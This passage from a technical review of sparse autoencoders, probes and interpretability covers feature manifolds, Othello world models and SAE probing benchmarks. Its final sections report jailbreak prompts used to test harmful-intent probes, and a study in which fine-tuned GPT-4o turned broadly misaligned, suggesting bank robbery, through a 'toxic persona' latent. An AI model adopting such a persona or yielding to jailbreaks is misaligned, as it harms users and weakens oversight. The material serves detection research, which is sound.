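Gurnee and colleagues found similar rebounds in the real model and call them ringing. Attention's softmax makes the model robust to them. Circles of several frequencies approximate the real curve, explaining at most 10% less of its variance than the best possible set of the same number of dimensions.

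Some of the model's attention heads do this by twisting the curve for the current count until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A single head's output doesn't distinguish five remaining characters from 17, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. Later, it stores the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. The same weights work along the whole curve, which is strong evidence that the curve is a feature of the model.

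The researchers' dictionary was a crosscoder, which covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten of them respond to the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55. Two or three are active at a time, and the ranges get wider for larger counts. Together they reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks. The dictionary therefore captured the count but split it into pieces, and you can't tell from any single latent that the ten belong to one variable.

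The latents still made the discovery possible. The team first tried probes and interventions without success, partly because they didn't know that the model represents the current count and the line width separately. But the latents were also confusing, because dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks and their roles became clear only on the artificially wrapped text. Gurnee and colleagues say that dictionary users face a "complexity tax" because they have to describe many interactions between latents where the model performs one rotation. A follow-up on openly available models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, also found latents with hill-shaped responses to position, and reported that automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

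A few latents may also be mismatched with the model. Three of them respond to roughly the same range of counts, but one fires more on long lines and another fires mainly near the end of a line. These latents combine the count with the line width, while the model represents the two separately so that its attention heads can compare them. The latents would match the model only if some later layer uses those combinations.

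### How SAEs cover a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a feature manifold:

- In compact capture, a small, fixed group of latents handles the whole manifold. The group has about as many latents as the manifold's subspace has dimensions, and their values act as coordinates.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own small region, and latents for different regions rarely fire together.
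- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

They use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution. All three can give accurate reconstructions, so the reconstruction error can't tell them apart.

The team first tested this on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation vector was a sum of points from a few of the shapes, in 128 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and measured how well a small group of latents could reconstruct each shape. Reconstruction was best with about four active latents per input. The SAEs shattered the shapes when fewer latents were active and diluted them when more were.

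They then trained five kinds of SAE on activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The variance explained kept rising after the number of latents had well exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so the SAEs had spread the manifold over more latents than it has dimensions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the interpretability company that led the study, gives temperature as an example. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the curve, and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other.

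This is fragmentation, but the years manifold is a less clear case. Most of the SAEs had latents for a year's last digit, which fire every ten years, and others for its decade. If later layers use the digit and decade separately, these latents may match the model's variables better than a single curve would.

Dilution might also explain why SAEs with different random starting points learn different latents, since two SAEs could divide the same curve in different places. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, the individual latents matched poorly, but the SAEs agreed well on how points on a given manifold relate to one another. Dilution can't fully explain poor recovery, because SAEs also missed most of the planted features in artificial data where every feature was a single direction.

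### Putting the pieces back together

If a curve is spread over many latents, a researcher can try to work out which ones belong together. Latents that point in similar directions are an obvious choice, but those for opposite sides of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents fire together. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

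p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum is over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. Compact capture produces positive values within a group, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces both. The method therefore groups latents with strong couplings of either sign.

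On nine latents from three known manifolds, the Ising couplings separated the groups clearly. So did a simpler measure of how often one latent fires when another does, but similarity of direction did not. When applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that the researchers hadn't been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a measurement is in scientific text.

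They describe the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. Another problem is that two latents may exclude each other only because their topics rarely appear in the same text.

### When curves use up the dictionary

Tiling can also make an SAE miss other features, because latents that cover a common curve aren't available for anything else. Suppose an SAE with an L1 penalty has to reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1. With four evenly spaced latents, it can reconstruct any point perfectly from the two nearest directions, and the two activations add up to 1.27 on average. That average falls to 1.05 with eight latents and 1.01 with 24. The extra 20 latents reduce the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

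Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of allocation. Feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of inputs, and its loss when present is Lᵢ(nᵢ) if it gets nᵢ latents. Training divides a total of N latents among the features to minimise

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

A feature with a single direction and a fixed strength needs only one latent. A manifold's loss may keep falling slowly as more latents are used for it, for example in proportion to n^(−β), where n is the number of latents. Suppose a curve is present on 10% of inputs, its loss is n^(−0.2), and it already has 1,000 latents. Another latent for the curve would then lower the average loss by about 0.000005. A new latent for a feature of length 1 would have to fire on about five in a million inputs to lower the loss as much, so the dictionary would leave out rarer features of that length.

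The number of features a growing dictionary finds depends on how quickly features become rare. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and every feature is a manifold with the same β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N, when β is larger than α. When β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found by a factor of only about 6.3. In a simulation with one manifold among many ordinary features, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

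Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs are in this regime, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. Their model also assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature. When they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real manifolds are like that, the problem may not arise.

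The character-counting curve is some evidence against the worry. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided it into very similar ranges, although some latents did split according to line width. One curve can't settle the question for a whole model, but it shows that a larger dictionary doesn't always divide a curve more finely.

### Searching for belief simplices

Small transformers learn belief states that lie in simplices, such as triangles, which are regions rather than curves. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for similar simplices in Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows which hidden states the beliefs would be about.

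He took a public SAE with 16,384 latents and grouped latents whose directions lie near a common low-dimensional subspace. He then computed each group's contribution to the reconstruction and fitted a simplex to it. A point's coordinates in the simplex show how close it is to each corner. On a small transformer trained on five known processes at once, the method found all five, though the recovered clusters explained only 61% of the variance in the beliefs on average. In Gemma-2-9B, it produced 13 promising clusters of 4 to 26 latents.

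Tiling could produce such a shape by accident. If three latents each respond to a different kind of text, their contributions may fill a triangle even if the model never represents a mixture of the three. Levinson reasoned that, in that case, one latent would predict the model's next token about as well as the full set of coordinates. If the model does represent a mixture, the coordinates should do better. He compared how well each predicted the log-probabilities of 50 tokens, separately for points near the corners and for points inside the simplex.

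The coordinates predicted significantly better in five of the 13 clusters, and two of those passed both near the corners and inside. None of the three control clusters, which he built from randomly grouped latents, passed either test. But three controls are too few to rule out luck. If five of the 16 clusters had passed by chance, all five would still have been among the 13 about 29% of the time.

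The comparison also favours the coordinates, because even a triangle has two, while a single latent provides only one number. Two latents that track separate things could together predict more than either alone, even without any mixture. A fairer test would compare the coordinates with two or three latents at once.

The most interesting cluster has six latents and seems to represent grammatical person, with corners for first, second and third person. Pushing the activations towards a corner produced text of the intended kind 42% of the time, the best result of any cluster, though one control reached 36%. But this cluster passed the prediction test only near the corners, and mixtures should matter most inside the simplex. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. If the simplices are real, the SAE has split each one across several latents, but it isn't yet clear that they are real.

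### Activations that change along a text

Curves and simplices keep the same shape wherever they occur. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) considers the separate problem that language-model activations change systematically as a text goes on.

Their argument starts by reading the SAE loss as a statement about probability. Minimising squared error plus λS(z) is equivalent to finding the most probable latent values, if a list z has a prior probability proportional to exp(−λS(z)). The loss simply adds up over the tokens, so the prior for a whole text is a product:

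P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × … × P(z_T)

The SAE loss treats the latents at one position as independent of those at every other position. It also assumes that the number of active latents follows the same distribution at the start of a text and 500 tokens later.

Real activations don't behave like this. In two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that activations take steadily more dimensions to describe at later positions in a text. Up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations lies in the subspace spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, 500 random vectors would explain only about 22%.

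The independence assumption matters less than it might seem, because the SAE loss allows a latent to stay on for a whole paragraph if that lowers the reconstruction error, although it doesn't reward consistency. The assumption of constant sparsity can cause more problems, especially with TopK, which uses the same number of latents for every input. Lubana and colleagues prove that if this number is no larger than the local dimension of a manifold, an SAE with low error has to switch between sets of latents even for neighbouring points.

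Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into two parts:

x_t ≈ Dz_p + Dz_n

The predictable part, z_p, is a weighted average of codes for earlier tokens, with weights from an attention layer trained along with the dictionary. The novel part, z_n, comes from an ordinary SAE encoder applied to what is left over. Only the novel part has to be sparse. This method and a BatchTopK SAE both explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations on web text.

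The two parts capture different things. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into components that change slowly and quickly along the text, then used CKA to measure how similar each was to the codes. The predictable code scored 0.75 on the slow component, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37. In 50 short stories, the predictable code was much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. SAE codes showed little of this difference and mostly grouped tokens by word.

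The researchers also tried sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb. The predictable codes grouped the words by the correct reading, whereas the SAE codes followed the misleading one.

Some of these results follow from how the tool works. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their past, so averages over that past will be similar whatever the model does. The attention layer could also compute some of the context itself instead of recovering what the model has computed. The sentence experiment is harder to explain this way, but it also measures similarity between codes, not what later layers use.

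Ordinary SAEs don't seem to omit this information, since their reconstructions are about equally good. More likely, they split slowly changing variables across latents that switch on and off from word to word. Single latents that mix a slow and a fast component would also be a mismatch if later layers use the two separately, but nobody has shown that later layers do this.

### Blocks instead of single directions

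A more direct response to feature manifolds is to change what a dictionary entry is. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers, in which each entry is a small subspace. The reconstruction is

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Each z_g is now a list of b numbers and each D_g is a block of b directions. With b = 1, this is an ordinary SAE. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a version that computes z_g for every block, keeps the k blocks with the largest norm (the length of z_g as a vector) and sets the rest to zero. This limits the number of active blocks, but not how many directions each active block can use.

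A block with b = 2 can hold the whole circle of weekdays. Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78), with a norm of 1. A weaker Tuesday is (0.31, 0.39), with a norm of 0.5 and the same angle. The norm measures how strongly the feature is present, and the angle identifies the day. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that rotating the coordinates, and the block's directions to match, changes neither the reconstruction nor the norms, so the individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. The same paper shows a single block with b = 3 reconstructing a helix.

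Goodfire reports that block-sparse featurizers recover planted shapes much more faithfully than an SAE does. This is encouraging, but the planted data are sums of points from a few low-dimensional shapes, which is the structure the method assumes.

Blocks of the right size should reduce fragmentation. They could also prevent some omissions, because a curve that fits in one block is unlikely to take up others that could represent different features. But three-dimensional blocks would still split the six-dimensional character-counting curve. Blocks that are too large may merge two unrelated features that often occur together, because putting both in one block uses one active block instead of two, with no loss of accuracy.

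A dictionary with blocks still measures reconstruction error as squared distance, so it can still omit a small contribution that a later layer depends on. In the example with 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace, a block with b = 50 could capture the subspace perfectly without showing whether later layers use it to identify elephants or to measure size.

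## What probes find that dictionaries do not

Researchers judge most dictionaries by how well they reconstruct the activations. A more specific test is to choose a property in advance, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful, and check whether a probe can still detect it in the reconstructed activations. If it can't, the dictionary may have missed a feature. But a person chose the property, so the network may never have had a variable for it.

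### What a gap between two probes shows

An SAE computes its latents and reconstruction from the activations alone, so neither can contain information that the activations lack. If a probe predicts a property better from the raw activations than an equally well-trained probe of the same kind does from the reconstruction, the SAE has either lost some information about that property or put it in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

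More often, researchers give the probe only a few latents, which makes a gap harder to interpret. Suppose a dictionary has 20 latents, each for a different and equally common kind of harmful request, and every harmful prompt activates exactly one of them. A probe that adds up all 20 latents catches every harmful prompt, while a probe limited to five catches a quarter.

The usual score for a probe is the AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. With ties counted as half, the five-latent probe scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63, even though nothing is missing from the dictionary.

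The skip-connection example showed that a probe can decode a variable that no later layer uses, so researchers usually run two kinds of check.

A control task keeps the activations and the type of probe but uses labels that the network can't have learned. For instance, a researcher could give every word a random label, A or B, and train the probe to predict the label of the current word. Suppose a probe for parts of speech is right 95% of the time. If the same kind of probe gets 93% on the random labels, the part-of-speech probe could be succeeding mostly by memorising words. If it gets 60%, memorising explains much less of the part-of-speech probe's success. A related check keeps the real labels but randomises the network's weights.

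These controls don't show that the network uses the property, so researchers usually also intervene on the activations. They change them until the probe gives a different answer, then check whether the network's output changes as it should if the network uses the property. This can go wrong, as in the activation-patching example, but when an intervention produces many specific predicted changes, they are much harder to explain any other way.

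### Black and white, or mine and yours

The board game Othello shows how much a probe's result can depend on the choice of labels. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers also chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorised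 games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the random network. They concluded that OthelloGPT represents the board, but not linearly.

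In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares at the best layer, while their linear probe for black, white and empty never got above 75%.

The training objective explains the difference. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that working out which moves are legal only requires knowing which discs belong to the player whose turn it is and which belong to the opponent. Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white lets the network use the same weights on every turn, without separate weights for each player's turns or an extra step to convert the colours.

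The two sets of labels contain the same information if we know whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white.

| Disc | Turn | m × t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine (1) | Black (1) | 1 | Black |
| Mine (1) | White (−1) | −1 | White |
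| Yours (−1) | Black (1) | −1 | White |
| Yours (−1) | White (−1) | 1 | Black |

A linear probe fails because no weighted sum of m and t gives the right colour in all four cases. A probe with a hidden layer can compute their product. The 75% accuracy is consistent with this, since about 53% of squares are empty, and a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time.

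Interventions support the claim that the network uses its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.72 to 0.10, about as few as with the more complicated method of Li and colleagues. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

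A fixed list of human labels, like a fixed dictionary, can miss a variable that the objective created. Someone who had tried linear probes only for black and white, the obvious labels for discs on an Othello board, could have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network represents which discs the last move flipped, a variable few people would have listed. A probe for it reached an F1 of 0.97, and subtracting its direction changed the predicted moves roughly as expected.

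Even probes trained with the right labels don't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, OthelloGPT sometimes identifies the legal moves before the layer where the probes read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have simpler circuits for nearly full boards, although editing its internal representation of the board still works late in the game.

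*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a related problem that Vafa and colleagues found in a version trained on championship games. When two different openings lead to the same board, this version may predict a move after one but not the other. A probe that decoded the same board in both cases would not reveal this inconsistency.

### Sparse autoencoders on board games

Board games are useful for testing SAEs because researchers know the state of the board after every move. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses these known board states to estimate what share of the true features an SAE learns.

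Whether a dictionary has found a feature depends on what counts as success. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes an earlier attempt to find a single OthelloGPT latent for each possible state of each square. The search found accurate latents for only 33 of the 192 states (64 squares, each black, white or empty). If it used black and white as labels, this result is weak evidence about the SAE, because colour is m × t, which a single ReLU latent can't compute any better than a linear probe can.

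Cao and colleagues report that they could decode the board from all the SAE latents together as well as they could from the raw activations. Together with the search for single latents, this suggests that much of the board is spread over several latents rather than missing. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) goes further, arguing that SAEs give a more robust and better separated picture of OthelloGPT's features than linear probes do, and that probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification.

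Cao and colleagues also found a task where latents were more useful than raw activations. They wanted to detect illegal moves without any labels, so they measured how far the activation vector moves from one turn to the next:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖

They standardised these distances using 2,000 legal games and looked for points where the steps became unusually short. This gave an AUC of about 0.68 on the raw activations and 0.75 on the latents of a Gated SAE, the best of the eight SAE types they tried. The latents can't contain more information than the activations, but the SAE's nonlinear encoder can make a difference easier to detect. Picking the best of eight inflates the result somewhat, although several of the others also beat the raw activations. Linear probes trained with labels on the activations accurately separated legal moves from illegal ones.

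Labels can also influence which dictionary researchers use. *Playing Dumb* (2026), which studies the chess model Maia-2, compared SAEs partly by how well their best latents matched 93 labelled chess concepts, because reconstruction loss doesn't show whether a dictionary captures the structure of chess. This is sensible, but the score doesn't rise when a dictionary finds a variable that isn't on the list.

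### Probing contests on language models

Nobody has a full list of the variables in a language model, so researchers have compared probes on properties that people care about. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and recorded the activations at the last token.

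Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods, including nearest neighbours and a small MLP.

With so many methods and datasets, some SAE probes will score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who tries every method and uses the one with the best validation score on the test data. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

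They had hoped that SAEs would help more in difficult conditions, where a short list of meaningful latents might prevent overfitting.

| Condition | What they changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | All methods, with and without SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
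| Shifted data | New languages, altered names and other changes in eight datasets | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, and they often generalised worse than logistic regression to shifted data. On the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. This could be fragmentation if the model has one variable for living rooms in any language, but the latent would be correct if the model's variable is for the English phrase.

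Some of the apparent advantages of SAEs came from comparing them with weak baselines. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used the largest value of each latent anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes also used only the last token. But the figure fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes combine information from the whole text too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a stronger baseline.

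The study still found uses for latents. One that fires on ungrammatical sentences helped reveal that a well-known grammar dataset contains many wrong labels. On the mislabeled examples, this latent matched the corrected labels better than logistic regression did. Another latent showed that in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, which a classifier could use as a shortcut. Logistic regression could reveal both problems too, but latents often come with ready-made descriptions, which makes this kind of inspection easier.

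SAEs with a larger L0 did better in these tests, which fits the evidence that L0 is too low in many public SAEs. Newer types of SAE improved the results slightly, but not significantly. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true variables might give only a mild advantage in probing.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a property that matters for safety, whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to detect it. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, additions meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked, for example, how many words it contained.

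The team trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on similar prompts and on a set from other sources, with different jailbreaks and harmless disguises. They expected sparse SAE probes to do best on the unfamiliar prompts because these probes would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect even on unfamiliar prompts, with an AUC above 0.999. No single dictionary latent could fit even the training data well. Probes on around 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones.

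The team also trained linear probes on the SAE reconstructions. This tests for omission more directly because the probe can use everything the SAE kept. The table shows how much the AUC fell compared with a probe on the raw activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With extra training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

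A drop of 0.048 means the SAE probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the probe on the raw activations. So the original SAE kept nearly all the information a probe uses on familiar prompts but lost some of what it uses on unfamiliar ones.

SAE probes may do worse than linear probes because the original SAEs were trained on ordinary text rather than the model's conversations. Training them further on chat data closed about half the gap, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well. Adding the prompts from the probing experiment to the SAE's training data made no significant difference, though the team warns that the results were noisy. If the SAE lacked the right latents only because it hadn't seen such prompts, we would expect adding them to help.

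SAEs helped to clean the data. In an early version of the training set, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the researchers noticed this because a latent for question marks separated the two classes so well. Fixing the problem probably helped the ordinary probes too, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to SAEs. The team still decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority because of these and several other negative results, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploration.

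### What the reconstruction error contains

Probes for chosen properties can only find losses that someone thought to look for. Engels and colleagues instead studied the whole reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, where x is the original activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. A linear regression that predicted e from x explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. A regression that predicted only the squared length of the error did better, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95.

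If an SAE left out some directions entirely, we would expect its error to be a linear function of the activations. When a feature's direction is perpendicular to the others and no latent represents it, the error along that direction equals the feature's value, and a linear regression can predict it perfectly. If the SAE has a latent for the feature but drops small values, the error is not linear. For a feature that is equally often 0, 0.3 or 2, dropping the 0.3 produces errors of 0, 0.3 and 0, and a straight line explains only about 14% of their variance.

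Engels and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.5 between the predicted error and the activations, which suggests that SAEs largely fail to learn some subspaces. An SAE can also produce linear error by making every reconstruction too small, but the predicted error would then point in nearly the same direction as the activations, with a cosine close to 1.

In the middle layers, the remaining, nonlinear part of the error stayed about the same size as the SAEs got larger at a fixed L0. If that trend continues, adding latents won't remove it. A better method for choosing which latents to activate barely reduced it either. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for those trained on the linear part, and their latents were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, but they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary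 features that additional latents could capture.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced Gemma-2-9B's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, its next-token loss rose. Adding either part of the error back reduced this increase roughly in proportion to the part's size, though the linear part may have reduced it slightly more for its size.

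This still doesn't tell us which variables are in the error. SAE errors seem to matter about as much as other realistic changes of the same size. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that they raise the loss more than random changes of the same length, which seemed to suggest that SAEs were especially likely to drop important information. But Engels and colleagues note that later work by Heimersheim and others found no such effect when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activation vectors.

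### When SAE probes win

The most prominent favourable result for SAEs comes from a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes using SAE probes to detect personal information in text handled by AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic data and reports that they generalised to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire is describing its own product, but the deployment tested the same kind of generalisation that SAEs failed to improve in the harmful-intent experiments.

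Goodfire also reports that the SAE probes cost 15 to 500 times less than using a language model to judge each text, with comparable accuracy. This mainly supports using probes in general, since an ordinary linear probe is also cheap to run.

The type of property may explain part of the disagreement. Personal information includes fairly concrete things, such as names and addresses, which may well have their own latents. Harmful intent is less concrete, because it depends on what the user wants and on someone's judgement about which requests are harmful. Smith and colleagues note that SAE probes in the study of 113 datasets also did better on simple properties with one highly relevant latent than on subtle ones.

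### A failed dictionary or a human concept

When an SAE probe performs worse than an ordinary probe, the dictionary may have failed to learn one of the network's variables, or the network may never have represented the human concept as a unit. Smith and colleagues consider both explanations in the case of harmful intent. The concept may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's variables, or the SAE may have learned the relevant variables badly or missed some of them. They also suggest that the SAE may have latents for accidental patterns in the training data that are as good as its latents for the real signal, in which case limiting the probe to a few latents wouldn't favour the real signal. They suspect a mixture of these causes.

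Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objects that sparse probes are a poor test of a dictionary. Marks expects that even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than ordinary probes. The dictionary with 20 latents for kinds of harmful request shows how this could happen. An ordinary probe can combine any number of variables into one direction that matches a human label, even if no later layer uses that direction.

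One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one means the SAE didn't find the right concepts, whether or not harmful intent is a real concept for the model. That is a fair complaint if the aim is to detect harmful prompts, but the gap is weaker evidence that the dictionary missed the model's own variables.

The probes on reconstructions help here because they don't depend on how many latents represent the concept. The drop on unfamiliar prompts shows that the SAE lost some useful information. But that information could be many small contributions that the ordinary probe had added together, so the drop doesn't show that the model has a single variable for harmful intent.

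In Othello, researchers could separate the two explanations because they knew what the objective rewarded and could test predictions by editing the board. Makelov and colleagues had a similar advantage with names in GPT-2 small, since earlier work had traced the relevant variables. For harmful intent, the model's training gives only a rough guide to its variables. A chat model that has learned to refuse some requests probably has variables that affect when it refuses, but their boundaries needn't match the labels in a research dataset.

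A commenter on the DeepMind post called such a variable "schmarmful intent". It might agree with the human label on nearly every prompt but differ on the unusual prompts in a harder test. A latent that matched the variable perfectly would then score worse on that test than a probe trained on the human labels. The commenter suggested testing how well latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. The DeepMind experiments didn't test this, because they labelled a prompt "harmful" even when a jailbreak made the model comply.

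## Dictionaries applied after the objective has changed

For harmful intent, researchers could only guess which variables the model's training had created. Fine-tuning trains a finished network further on new data or for a new reward. Researchers can compare the network before and after, and they know what the extra training rewarded. They can then check whether a dictionary fitted to activations from before fine-tuning describes what the new objective added.

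Fine-tuning usually changes the training data as well as the objective, so the effect of the objective is hard to isolate. When a company turns a model that predicts web text into a chat assistant, it trains the model on conversations and also rewards good answers, and either change could create a new feature. The studies that best isolate the objective give copies of a network the same prompts and train them towards different answers.

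A dictionary for one layer also can't show every change. As in the colour and shape example, fine-tuning might alter only the later layers that take that layer's activations as input, which would leave the dictionary unchanged.

### What an old dictionary does with a new variable

Suppose fine-tuning adds a variable to the layer. In a simple two-dimensional case, the old dictionary has one latent, along (1, 0). The table shows what happens when the new variable goes up by 1.

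| Direction of the new variable | Change in the old latent | Left in the reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

If the new variable has direction (0, 1), the dictionary omits it. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), an existing latent becomes more active, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had reused an old variable.

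Steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations, can help avoid this mistake. If steering the original network along (1, 0) produces the new behaviour, its later layers must have responded to that direction before fine-tuning.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to find out what had changed inside the model (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

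The researchers generated 6,000 user requests in each of eight areas, such as health and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each kind of answer. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. Copies trained on correct answers didn't become misaligned. Since the requests were the same, the difference must come from the answers used in training.

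The SAE had 2.1 million latents. The team trained it on middle-layer activations for part of GPT-4o's pre-training data, so its training data included none of the bad advice. They ran it on the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

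The strongest of the ten latents fires mainly on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in this latent's activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several of the other nine fire on sarcasm.

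Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of character during pre-training. Making a toxic or sarcastic character more active lowers the loss on bad advice, but it also changes how the model answers other questions. If so, the old dictionary worked because training on the new objective mostly reused old variables. The steering results support this, since the original model already responded to the toxic persona direction.

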